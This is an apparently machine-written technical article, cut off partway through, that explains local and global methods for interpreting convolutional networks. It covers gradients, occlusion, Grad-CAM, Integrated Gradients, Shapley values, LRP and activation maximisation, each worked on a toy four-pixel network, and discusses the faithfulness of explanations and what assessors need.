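# Explaining the decisions of convolutional neural networks: local and global methods, their combination, and what they can prove to assessors and regulators

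## How a convolutional network decides, and what there is to explain

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a computer model that recognises what is in an image. It slides small grids of numbers, called weights, across the image and combines the results, layer after layer, into a score for each class it can assign. Engineers choose the architecture, which is the number of layers and how they connect, but not the weights. Training sets these by running labelled images through the network and repeatedly adjusting each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The design goes back to Kunihiko Fukushima's neocognitron of 1980, and from 1996 several American banks used a CNN to read the amounts on cheques. CNNs became the dominant method of image recognition after 2012, when AlexNet, with 60 million weights, won a contest to sort photographs into 1,000 categories.

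A convolutional network learns its weights from data, so no one can look up in a specification why it labelled one scan cancerous and the next one healthy. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) try to recover such reasons, or to build networks whose reasons are visible from the start.

Vision transformers have increasingly replaced CNNs for most vision tasks, sometimes in hybrids of the two, according to *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science* (2026). A vision transformer, an architecture borrowed from language models, cuts an image into patches and combines information across all of them, whereas a CNN's filter covers only a small neighbourhood at a time. CNNs are still used where the hardware is small or the answer has to come fast. *A Hardware-Aware Comprehensive Study of Edge Vision Deployment* (Le, Le and Vo, 2026) surveyed models that run on the device itself, in cameras,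 robots and sensors. It found that lightweight CNNs are the standard baseline on mid-range boards and that transformers are still severely limited, partly because the computation in a transformer's attention step grows with the square of the number of patches. For finding objects in live video, *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes the mainly convolutional YOLO family as the most widely deployed real-time detector in industry. This is a developer's claim about its own products, and the paper acknowledges that transformer detectors have narrowed the accuracy gap.

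The evidence on whether CNNs or transformers work better for medical imaging is mixed. *Deep Learning-Based Segmentation of Peritoneal Cancer Index Regions from CT Imaging* (2026) still treats nnU-Net, a CNN that outlines organs and tumours, as the state of the art, and in *Benchmarking CNN-based Models against Transformer-based Models for Abdominal Multi-Organ Segmentation* (2026) a CNN beat three transformer-based models on one set of abdominal scans. But the transformer in *MedDINOv3* (2025) outscored nnU-Net by 2.6 and 5.49 points on two organ datasets, measured by the overlap between predicted and true outlines, and roughly equalled it on two tumour datasets. Transformers can also be used to train CNNs, as in *DINOv3* (2025), where a transformer with seven billion weights served as teacher to a family of much smaller CNNs meant for devices with little computing power.

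### From pixels to a class score

A filter is a small grid of weights. At each place in the image, the network multiplies the pixels under the filter by the matching weights and adds up the products, so the sum is large where the image resembles the pattern in the weights. Sliding the filter over the whole image produces a map of these sums, called a channel. A layer has many filters and produces one channel per filter, and these channels together form the input to the next layer's filters.

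The network applies two simpler operations between the filters. The rectified linear unit (ReLU) keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Pooling shrinks a channel by replacing each block of neighbouring values with their maximum, average or sum. At the end, the network computes a weighted sum of the values left in the channels for each class, called the class score or logit. A fixed formula then turns the scores of all the classes into probabilities.

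A network small enough to compute by hand illustrates the steps. It has a single convolutional layer with two channels, and one class, "horse". Its input image has four pixels, (2, 1, 0, 3), with higher numbers for brighter pixels. Each filter is applied to two patches, (2, 1) and (0, 3). Channel A responds to coat texture and has weights (1, 1). Channel B responds to a photographer's watermark and has weights (1, −1). ReLU is applied to each filter's output, and pooling then adds each channel's two results.

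| Channel | Left patch (2, 1) | Right patch (0, 3) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, "coat texture", weights (1, 1) | 2 + 1 = 3 | 0 + 3 = 3 | 6 |
| B, "watermark", weights (1, −1) | 2 − 1 = 1 | 0 − 3 = −3, which ReLU sets to 0 | 1 |

The class score is A + 2B = 6 + 2 × 1 = 8.

Suppose that many of the horse pictures in the training data came from one photographer, who put a watermark on each. The watermark is a spurious cue because it predicts the label in that data but has nothing to do with horses. Training cannot distinguish a spurious cue from a proper one, since relying on either reduces the error, and in this network it gave the watermark channel twice the weight of the coat channel. The network may do well on test pictures from the same collection, but it will also add horse points to a picture of a lorry with the same watermark.

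The two channels have names only to make the example easier to follow. In a trained network, a channel has just an index number, and someone has to find out what it responds to.

### Why the weights do not give the rule away

Anyone with a trained network's file can inspect every weight, but multiplying the layers together can give the wrong contribution for each pixel. The small network has six weights, two for each filter and two for the final sum. Multiplying its layers gives each patch a contribution of three times its first pixel, minus its second, because 1 + 2 × 1 = 3 and 1 + 2 × (−1) = −1. For the left patch this gives 5, which is right. For the right patch it gives −3, but that patch added 3 to the score, so the total comes to 2 instead of 8.

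The error comes from the ReLU, which switched channel B off in the right patch but left it on in the left one. The network therefore applied different rules to the two patches, and another image would produce a different pattern of active channels. One can list all the patterns for the small network, but large networks have too many. AlexNet had 650,000 units, most of them with a ReLU, and VGG-16, a 2014 CNN used in many explanation experiments, has 138 million weights.

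Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, compare understanding a network from its weights to reverse engineering a compiled program, with the weights as machine instructions. They name three obstacles. First, a weight between two hidden channels is meaningless until we know what the channels represent, just as an instruction is opaque until we know what its variables represent. Second, the interesting relations are often between channels several layers apart, so no single weight describes them. Third, there are too many weights to inspect, so they looked only at the largest and could not say how much they missed by leaving out the many small ones.

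They also found the ReLU problem in a real network, Google's InceptionV1. One of its channels detects boundaries between finely and coarsely patterned areas, whichever side each is on. Some channels two layers earlier strongly excite it in one arrangement and strongly inhibit it in the other. When the researchers multiplied the layers' weights together, the two effects cancelled, and the earlier channels appeared to have no influence.

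People can, in principle, still interpret a network's weights. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) argues that features and the weights connecting them form circuits, often with fewer than a dozen features, which people can study rigorously. In InceptionV1, for instance, a channel that detects cars uses window detectors in the upper part of its receptive field and wheel detectors in the lower part. But a circuit of that size is a small part of such a network, and some channels are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things and no single name describes them.

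### What counts as an explanation

An explanation can be local, covering one prediction on one input, or global, covering the network in general. For the image above, a local explanation might attribute 6 of the 8 points to channel A and 2 to channel B, or it might divide the 8 points among the four pixels. Dividing them among the pixels produces an attribution map (also called a saliency map or heat map), which gives each pixel or region a number for its contribution to the class score. There are several formulas for dividing the points, and they give different results.

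A global explanation describes what a network, or a part of it, has learned across many inputs. For example, it might show that channel B responds wherever a bright pixel precedes a darker one, and that this pattern is usually the watermark in the training data. A property that a person can name, such as "watermark", "striped" or "wheel", is a concept. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) points out that one can also apply a global technique to a subgroup of the data, which falls between local and global explanation. Someone who knows what channel B responds to still does not know whether it was active on this photograph, and a local map that puts weight on the left patch does not identify the pattern there as a watermark.

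Most of these techniques are post hoc, meaning that they explain an already trained network without changing it. Researchers call the alternative ante hoc, or interpretable by design: they constrain the network before training so that people can understand how it works.

The quality of an explanation depends on its faithfulness and its plausibility, which are easy to confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model computed, and plausibility is how convincing people find it. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) draws this distinction for language systems, but it applies equally well to images. Explaining the small network's verdict by the coat alone would be plausible, since a coat is a good reason to call something a horse, but unfaithful, since a quarter of the score came from the watermark. A heat map that highlighted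 the watermark would look broken to many viewers, but if it were correct, it would be the more valuable explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give that judge. They also imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because sensible-looking highlights would accompany right answers, but none of the highlights would show how the model reached its answer. So neither viewers' approval of an explanation nor their improved performance is evidence that it is faithful.

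Any explanation simplifies, so on some inputs it will depart from what the model did, and a critic who needs only one counter-example will find it. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore ask how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or kind of input, and whether that is enough for the purpose, rather than requiring perfect faithfulness. How faithful a method must be then depends partly on the purpose, which varies considerably.

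### Who asks, and what for

*Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of studies with users, divides the people who need explanations by role, as *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) also does. Developers want to debug or improve a model. Managers want to know what it can do and whether it complies with the rules. People who use it to make decisions need to know how far to trust it, and people affected by those decisions want to contest them or seek redress. Regulators audit the model. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar list in its study of a tool that helps intensive-care coordinators judge which patients can leave the unit. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) stresses that expertise and setting matter as well as role.

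Four of these people would put quite different questions to the small network, if it were a product and its verdict mattered.

| Who asks | What they have to settle | Their question about the small network |
|---|---|---|
| Developer looking for faults | What to repair before release | Does any channel respond to something irrelevant, and on how many images? |
| Clinician, or another professional, judging one image | Whether to accept this prediction | Did these 8 points come from the coat or from the watermark? |
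| Person affected by the decision | Whether there are grounds to dispute it | Without channel B the score is 6. Would the verdict have been the same? |
| Assessor certifying the product | Whether it is acceptable for its stated use | How often does channel B change the verdict, and how thorough was the search for other channels like it? |

The clinician and the affected person need an explanation of a single case. The clinician has perhaps a minute to read it and can check the scan independently. The affected person may never see the network and depends on what the hospital or agency passes on. The developer can take weeks and examine the network's internals. Even an unreliable method can help the developer by suggesting where to look, because a false alarm wastes only an afternoon.

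The assessor has the hardest position, because they must reach a conclusion about images that nobody has taken yet. Under European product rules, the assessor may work for a notified body, an organisation accredited to check certain products independently of their manufacturers. This kind of work is called assurance, which means giving people who did not build a system justified confidence in it. It usually relies on an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers often call this a safety case.

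An assurance case for the small network might claim that it reliably recognises horses in pictures from farm cameras. Narrower claims, each with its own evidence, would support this main claim. One of them would be that the network's decision does not depend on marks added by photographers. A heat map of one photograph could refute the claim about marks if the map is faithful, but it could hardly support that claim, which covers every photograph the cameras will ever take.

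### Five positions

Researchers disagree about what to offer these people. Some explain each decision with an attribution map, reasoning that people have to accept or reject decisions one at a time. Others describe what the network has learned as a whole, so that a fault like channel B is found once, for all images. A third group combines the two. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2023) argue that maps show where in an image the important features lie, that global methods show what a network can recognise, and that a person needs both for the same prediction.

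Those three take the trained network as given. Advocates of interpretable design would replace it with a network whose steps a person can follow, although Jacovi and Goldberg caution that "inherently interpretable" is itself a claim that someone has to verify. Others would test only the network's behaviour, for example by showing it unwatermarked photographs of horses and watermarked photographs of lorries and counting the errors.

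The disputes between these camps are largely about facts. Researchers can check, at least in part, whether an attribution map shows what the network used, and whether a concept such as "watermark" is one the network uses or only one supplied by the person who named the channel. Experiments can show whether people who receive explanations catch more of a network's mistakes. The remaining questions are partly legal: whether any of this material is what a court, a regulator or an assessor is entitled to ask for, and whether it is strong enough to support a decision to put the product on the market.

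## The case for explaining each decision with an attribution map

Supporters of attribution maps argue that each explanation should cover a single decision, because people accept, overrule and contest a network's decisions one at a time. An attribution map does this by showing how much each part of one image contributed to one class score. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a doctor who sees which part of a scan led to a recommendation and can then compensate for the network's weaknesses.

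Attribution maps also require little preparation. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, apply their method to already trained classifiers without needing labels for individual pixels. Methods that test a network for a particular concept, such as "striped", need a labelled collection of examples. Achtibat and colleagues, who think that maps alone are not enough, accept that this requirement limits exploration with such methods. A developer who has never thought about watermarks will not collect examples of them, but a map can still have its highest values in the corner of the image that contains one.

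The small network, which gives the image (2, 1, 0, 3) a class score of 8, shows how each method divides those points among the pixels.

### Gradients

The gradient of the class score with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the score changes when that pixel becomes slightly brighter. One backward pass through the network, the same computation that training uses, gives the gradient for every pixel.

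In the left patch of the small network, both channels are active. Brightening pixel 1 by a small amount raises both channels by that amount, and B counts double, so the gradient is 1 + 2 = 3. Brightening pixel 2 raises A but lowers B, which gives 1 − 2 = −1. In the right patch, the ReLU has switched channel B off, so pixels 3 and 4 each have a gradient of 1. The full gradient is (3, −1, 1, 1). The earliest saliency maps dropped the sign of each gradient, so pixel 2, which counts against "horse", would have looked the same as pixels 3 and 4, which count in favour.

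A gradient measures how sensitive a model's output is to an input, which differs from how much that input contributed to the output. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with a model that predicts someone's capital in ten years as 1.05 times a slow investment plus 10 times a fast one. The fast investment has a much larger gradient, so an extra dollar would add more there. But if the person started with $100,000 in the slow investment and $1,000 in the fast one, the slow investment produced $105,000 of the final sum and the fast one $10,000.

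To get from sensitivity to contribution, one can multiply each gradient by the pixel's value. With F for the class score and xᵢ for the value of pixel i, the formula for gradient × input is:

Rᵢ = xᵢ × ∂F/∂xᵢ

For the small network this gives (2 × 3, 1 × −1, 0 × 1, 3 × 1) = (6, −1, 0, 3). Pixel 3 drops to zero because it is black in this image and so contributed nothing, although brightening it would raise the score.

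These four numbers add up to 8, the class score, because the network has no biases (constants that a layer adds to its sums), so doubling every pixel doubles the score. For any function that scales in this way, the products of gradient and input add up to its value. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, lists gradient × input as adding up correctly only for linear models. That is too strict, since the small network is not linear and its products still add up to the score.

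In a network with biases, the gradient × input attributions can sum to a value far from the output. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so gradient × input assigns x an attribution of zero, although x is the only input and the output is 1. Something similar can happen in a CNN when strong evidence saturates part of the network. Slightly more or less evidence then has almost no effect on that part's output, so the gradient is close to zero where the evidence is strongest.

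### Occlusion

Occlusion avoids gradients altogether. One covers part of the image, runs the network again and records how far the score falls. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus introduced it for CNNs in 2014, sliding a grey square across the picture. The version that Ancona and colleagues study replaces one pixel at a time with zero:

Rᵢ = F(x) − F(x with pixel i set to 0)

Blacking out pixel 1 leaves a left patch of (0, 1), which scores 1 instead of 5, so pixel 1 gets 4. Blacking out pixel 2 leaves (2, 0), which scores 6, so the total rises from 8 to 9 and pixel 2 gets −1. Pixel 3 is already black, so it gets 0, and pixel 4 gets 3. The result is (4, −1, 0, 3), which adds up to 6 rather than the original total of 8.

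Each of these numbers is a direct measurement that is easy to explain to someone outside the field, for example by saying that the score would have been 4 points lower without this pixel. These methods are slow because every covered area needs another run of the network. Ancona and colleagues cite one that can take hours for a single image. They also show that the map changes with the size of the square. On one photograph, only the larger squares produced a map that concentrated on the main subject.

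### Grad-CAM

Gradient-weighted class activation mapping, or Grad-CAM, produces a map with less detail so that people can read it easily. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) compute the map at the last convolutional layer. They reason that the channels there respond to recognisable things, such as parts of objects, and still record their location in the image, which later layers usually lose.

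The computation has two steps. For each channel k, one averages the gradient of the class score over all Z positions in the channel, and this average becomes the channel's weight. Then, at each position p, one multiplies every channel's value by its weight, adds up the products and sets negative totals to zero:

wₖ = (1/Z) × Σₚ ∂F/∂Aₖ(p)

L(p) = ReLU( Σₖ wₖ × Aₖ(p) )

Here Aₖ(p) is the value of channel k at position p. In the small network, raising channel A by 1 at either position raises the score by 1, and raising channel B by 1 raises it by 2, so the weights are 1 and 2. The left patch gets 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5 and the right patch gets 1 × 3 + 2 × 0 = 3, so the map is (5, 3). These values add up to the score, 8, only because this network computes the score as a weighted sum of its channel values. In most networks Grad-CAM values do not add up to the score and can only be used to rank regions.

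In VGG-16 the last convolutional layer has 14 × 14 positions, so the Grad-CAM map is a coarse grid that software enlarges to fit the photograph. The final ReLU removes every region that counted against the class, so the map cannot show evidence against the network's decision. Selvaraju and colleagues included the ReLU because maps without it sometimes highlighted other objects as well.

Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass, and it works on existing networks. An earlier method, class activation mapping (CAM), required engineers to replace the network's final layers and retrain it. Doing this to VGG-16 raised its classification error on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, from 30.4 to 33.4 per cent. Selvaraju and colleagues also drew boxes around the regions that Grad-CAM highlighted and compared them with boxes that people had drawn around the objects.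 For the network's top guess, the class or the box was wrong in 56.5 per cent of images, against 61.1 per cent for boxes based on plain gradients. This suggests that the maps find objects, but it doesn't establish that they are faithful. If a network relied on a watermark, a faithful map would highlight the watermark instead of the object and do worse on this test.

### Integrated Gradients and the baseline

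When we say that a pixel contributed 6 points, we are comparing the image with a baseline, an image in which that pixel contributed nothing. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that people assign blame in a similar way, by imagining the situation without the supposed cause. For object recognition they use a black image as the baseline, because it contains no objects and most networks give it a score close to zero. Gradient × input and one-pixel occlusion also use a black baseline, but only implicitly.

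Their own method, Integrated Gradients, starts from the baseline and fades in the image. At each stage of the fade one computes the gradient for every pixel. One then averages each pixel's gradients over the whole fade and multiplies the average by the total change in that pixel. With x′ for the baseline and t running from 0 (baseline) to 1 (full image), the formula is:

Rᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ( x′ + t(x − x′) ) dt

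Averaging the gradient over the fade solves the plateau problem. For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the gradient is 1 during the first half of the fade from 0 to 2 and 0 during the second half. The average is 0.5, so the attribution to x is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the whole rise in f.

The values always satisfy a property called completeness, which means that they add up to the difference between the score for the image and the score for the baseline:

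Σᵢ Rᵢ = F(x) − F(x′)

This is because each small step of the fade changes the score by the sum, over all pixels, of each pixel's gradient times its increase in brightness. Adding up these changes over all the steps gives the total change in the score, and adding up only pixel i's part gives Rᵢ. In practice, a computer approximates the fade with 20 to 300 images. Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check that the values add up to roughly the total change in the score, and to use more steps if they do not.

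In the small network, every stage of the fade from black is a dimmed copy of the same image. Pixel 1 is always twice as bright as pixel 2, so channel B stays on in the left patch and off in the right patch. The gradient is therefore (3, −1, 1, 1) throughout, and Integrated Gradients gives (6, −1, 0, 3), the same as gradient × input. In a larger network with biases, channels switch on and off during the fade, and the two methods differ.

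Completeness gives the attributions a unit. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) says that this property grounds the meaning of their size and sign, and *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) describes it as a complete accounting of the change in the function. A reader can take the 6 for pixel 1 as 6 points out of 8, and can add the values for several pixels to get the share of a region. Sundararajan and colleagues did this kind of addition for a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given protein. Bonded pairs of atoms accounted for 46 per cent of one prediction score, and all other pairs for −3 per cent.

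Completeness does not guarantee a sensible division, since giving all 8 points to pixel 1 would also satisfy it. The division also still depends on the baseline. If the baseline for the small network were a uniform grey, (1, 1, 1, 1), which scores 4, Integrated Gradients would give (3, 0, −1, 2), which adds up to 8 − 4 = 4. Pixel 2 now gets nothing because it is as bright as the baseline, and pixel 3 gets −1 because it is darker. With a black baseline, a black pixel can never receive credit or blame, which is a serious limitation where darkness is evidence, as it may be in a scan. Alternatives include using the average of the training images or a blurred copy of the picture as the baseline, or averaging the results over many training images used as baselines. Sarpong and Commey conclude that an attribution has meaning only relative to choices like this one, and that anyone who publishes a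 map should state them.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a joint payoff among players who had cooperated to earn it, and explanation methods treat pixels as the players and the class score as the payoff. One starts with the baseline image and uncovers the pixels one at a time, in some order, noting how much the score changes as each one appears. A pixel's Shapley value is its average change over every possible order. If v(S) is the score when only the pixels in a set S are uncovered, and n is the number of pixels, the formula is:

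Rᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all sets S that do not contain pixel i, |S| is the number of pixels in S, and the fraction is the share of pixel orderings in which exactly the pixels in S come before i.

The four pixels can appear in 24 possible orders. The two patches of the small network do not affect each other, so pixel 2's contribution depends only on whether pixel 1 has already appeared. In 12 orders, pixel 1 is still black when pixel 2 appears. The patch goes from (0, 0) to (0, 1), channel A rises by 1, channel B stays off, and the score rises by 1. In the other 12 orders, the patch goes from (2, 0) to (2, 1). Channel A again rises by 1, but channel B falls from 2 to 1 and counts double, so the score falls by 1. Pixel 2's average contribution is therefore 0. Pixel 1 adds 6 points if it comes before pixel 2 and 4 if it comes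 after, which averages 5. Pixels 3 and 4 average 0 and 3. The Shapley values are (5, 0, 0, 3), which also add up to 8.

Shapley proved that his method is the only one that always divides the full amount, treats interchangeable players equally, gives nothing to a player who never makes a difference, and, when two games are added together, gives each player the sum of their shares from both. Exact values take too much computing for most images because the number of sets doubles with every pixel. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features, and an image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000. Software therefore estimates the values from a sample of sets. KernelSHAP, for example, masks random sets of features, records the scores, and fits a weighted linear model whose coefficients estimate the Shapley values.

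A covered pixel can be replaced with the baseline, as above, or with values that are likely given the pixels still visible. The results agree only when features are independent, and neighbouring pixels in a photograph are not. Sarpong and Commey note that specialists are divided over which to use. Some want to avoid giving the network unnatural images, from which we learn little about its normal behaviour. Others object that likely replacements mix up what the network uses with what merely accompanies it in the data.

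### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the class score and passes it back through the network, one layer at a time, until it reaches the pixels. Bach and colleagues call the amount passed back relevance. Their central requirement is a conservation rule, under which every layer must hold the same total:

F(x) = Σ relevance in the last layer = … = Σ relevance in the first layer

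The rule fixes the total but not the shares. Bach and colleagues stress that they define LRP as a set of constraints, which many different algorithms could satisfy. The basic algorithm splits the relevance of each unit among its inputs in proportion to what each input contributed when the network made its prediction. If input i has value aᵢ and its connection to unit k has weight wᵢₖ, then input i receives:

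Rₖ × aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

The sum in the denominator runs over all the inputs of unit k. In the small network, the 8 points first divide into 6 for channel A and 2 for channel B. Channel A's 6 points divide equally between the two patches, because it responded with 3 in each. Both of channel B's points go to the left patch. The last step distributes the patches' points among the pixels.

| Channel and patch | Relevance to pass down | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
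|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, left | 3 | 2 | 1 | | |
| A, right | 3 | | | 0 | 3 |
| B, left | 2 | 4 | −2 | | |
| B, right | 0 | | | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 8 | 6 | −1 | 0 | 3 |

The row for channel B in the left patch shows how negative values arise. Pixel 1 contributed 2 to that channel and pixel 2 contributed −1, for a total of 1. Pixel 1 therefore receives 2/1 × 2 = 4 points, and pixel 2 receives −1/1 × 2 = −2 points.

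The result is again (6, −1, 0, 3). Ancona and colleagues proved that this basic rule, with a tiny constant added to the denominator to avoid division by zero, matches gradient × input when the network's only non-linear units are ReLUs. They found that it failed to produce meaningful maps with some other kinds of unit. In practice, people often use different rules in different layers. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, a study of microscope images of tissue, applies one rule to the final classification layer and another to the convolutional layers. Its heat maps show pixels that favour a class in red and pixels that count against it in blue.

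This freedom also draws the main complaint against LRP. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that two networks which give the same output for every input should receive the same explanation, and they constructed a pair for which LRP gives different ones. Gradients pass this test because they depend only on the function the network computes. A defender of LRP can reply that the method is meant to explain how a particular network computes its output, and that two networks which reach the same answers by different steps may deserve different explanations.

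### Why two complete maps disagree about pixel 2

| Method (black baseline) | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 6 | −1 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 6 | −1 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| LRP, basic rule | 6 | −1 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Shapley values | 5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Occlusion, one pixel at a time | 4 | −1 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Grad-CAM | 5 (left patch) | | 3 (right patch) | | 8 |

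Integrated Gradients and Shapley values use the same baseline and both divide exactly 8 points, yet Integrated Gradients gives pixel 2 −1 and Shapley gives it 0. Neither calculation contains a mistake. Pixel 2 raises the score when pixel 1 is dark and lowers it when pixel 1 is bright. Integrated Gradients brightens all the pixels together, so pixel 1 is always brighter than pixel 2 and only the harmful effect occurs. The Shapley calculation also includes images in which pixel 2 is visible while pixel 1 is still black, where pixel 2 raises the score.

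The value of −1 means that pixel 2 lowers the score by 1 as the whole picture brightens in proportion. The Shapley value of 0 means that pixel 2's gains and losses cancel when averaged over every order of uncovering the image. A blank spot on a Shapley map, such as pixel 2, therefore does not mean that the network ignores that pixel.

Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the same disagreement for a simpler function, which returns the smaller of two inputs. With inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the input of 1, because raising the other input further would not change the output. Shapley values give each input half, because the output stays at zero until both are present. Channel B contains this function, since its output on a patch equals the first pixel minus the smaller of the two. The methods therefore differ by half a point in how they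 divide the credit for the smaller value between pixels 1 and 2, and because channel B counts double, the maps differ by one point. Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented Integrated Gradients, call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other. Their formal requirements give no reason to choose either, since both methods satisfy completeness, give nothing to unused pixels and treat interchangeable pixels alike.

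A single number per pixel cannot capture everything in a case like this. Removing pixel 1 from the image lowers the score by 4 points, removing pixel 2 raises it by 1, and removing both lowers it by 5. No pair of values for the two pixels can match all three facts, because 4 − 1 is 3, not 5. Ancona and colleagues proved more generally that occlusion and the gradient methods they studied correctly predict the effect of removing every possible group of pixels only if the network behaves like a linear model. *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (2023) makes the related point that gradient-based methods generally fail to capture conflicts between features. In the small network, the −1 for pixel 2 hides a contribution of +1 from the coat channel and −2 from the watermark channel.

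The choice of method should therefore depend on what the reader wants to know. A reader who wants to know whether the decision would change without a certain mark on the image needs only to occlude that mark, but comparing the shares of several regions requires a complete method. Ancona and colleagues saw the difference in a CNN trained on handwritten digits. When they deleted pixels in order of importance, the occlusion ranking had more effect on the score over the first few deletions, but after about 20 the Integrated Gradients ranking had more.

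### Faults that maps have exposed

Attribution maps have helped developers find faults in their networks. Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a network that predicted the activity of molecules and noticed that several atoms received identical values despite being bonded to different neighbours. They traced this to a flaw in the architecture, which did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms. In a network that sorted questions by the type of answer they needed, the values showed that the word "charles" had become a trigger for "yes or no". Accuracy figures alone could easily hide both faults, although neither network worked on images. On a retinal photograph, the same method highlighted a few pixels that appeared to be lesions, with positive values around the edges and negative values inside, which suggests that the network was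 responding to the boundaries.

In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) draw the map over the training images instead of the image being classified. They first measure how much learning from a given training image would help or harm the network's prediction on the new image, by comparing the weight changes that training on each would produce. They then compute the gradient of that measure with respect to each pixel of the training image. In one test, the training photograph contained both a person and a dog. The map highlighted the person when the new image was of a person, and the dog when it was of a dog.

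Bacha and George report that these maps revealed shortcuts in which a network relied on a patch in the image, much as the small network relies on a watermark. They also report that conventional attribution methods missed these shortcuts. The result supports explaining decisions one at a time but counts against relying on conventional maps to do so. It comes from a research demonstration, not from a fault found in a product in use. Sarpong and Commey describe feature attribution as one of the dominant interfaces between complex models and their users, but this judgement about the field does not establish how often maps change what people do.

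### What defenders claim for a map

The inventors of these methods differ in how much they claim for them. Selvaraju and colleagues claim that Grad-CAM is more faithful to the network than earlier methods, helps to identify bias in datasets, and helps untrained users to tell a stronger network from a weaker one. Sundararajan and colleagues claim only that their formal requirements rule out errors introduced by the method. They turned to these requirements because they could find no experiment that distinguished a method's errors from the network's, and they say they have not addressed how features interact or what logic the network follows. Other researchers have since designed tests of faithfulness, and some popular methods have failed them.

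Sarpong and Commey add that most attribution methods do not measure real-world causes. A high value on a shadow in a scan means that the shadow raised the score relative to the baseline, which is not evidence that the shadow is related to the disease. They also argue that when two maps use different baselines or different ways of removing pixels, a disagreement between them comes from those choices and is not evidence about the network. An expert who challenges a decision with a second map that uses a different baseline has therefore not yet shown that the first map was wrong.

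Even with the method and baseline fixed, the same image can need different maps for different questions. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) finds no consensus on what such maps are for. A map that highlights fur texture may explain why a network chose "husky" over "shih-tzu", but it would not explain why the network chose "dog" over "cat". Integrated Gradients can handle either comparison, because it can divide any number the network computes among the image's pixels. Dividing the husky score gives the evidence for "husky", and dividing the husky score minus the shih-tzu score gives the evidence for choosing "husky" over "shih-tzu". Someone who presents a map to a clinician or a court has to state which number it divides.

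## The case for describing what the network has learned as a whole

An assessor who approves an image classifier approves every decision it will make. Supporters of global explanation conclude that the assessor needs to know the rule the network applies, which a set of heat maps does not provide. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, imagine heat maps of two cat pictures, with the ears brighter in one than in the other. Each map covers only its own picture, so someone has to look through many maps and guess how much ears matter to "cat" in general.

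Two different rules can produce the same map. The small network's class score for the image (2, 1, 0, 3) is 8, which gradient × input divides into (6, −1, 0, 3). Suppose a second network has no ReLU and computes 3 times pixel 1, minus pixel 2, plus pixel 3, plus pixel 4. It gives this image the same score and the same map. But on the image (0, 3, 0, 3), the small network's score is 6 and the second network's is 0. The map was correct for both networks, but an assessor who had only the map could not have predicted this difference.

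Heat maps also leave the viewer to work out what is in the highlighted region. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) shows a picture of an astronaut on the Moon that a CNN labelled "shovel". The heat map marked part of the picture but didn't explain the mistake. The paper's own method suggested that the network had picked up on dirt, which is common in pictures of shovels, and had mistaken the astronaut's trousers for the ski trousers of someone clearing snow.

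### Finding what a channel responds to

Activation maximisation looks for the input that makes a channel respond most strongly. One can create such an input from scratch, which Olah and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, describe as generating an idealised example of what the network is looking for. The search usually starts from random noise. At each step, one computes the gradient of the channel's value with respect to every pixel and moves the pixels a little way along it:

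x ← x + η × ∂Aₖ/∂x

Here x is the image, Aₖ is the value of channel k and η is a small step size. Unlike training, this procedure adjusts the image and keeps the weights fixed.

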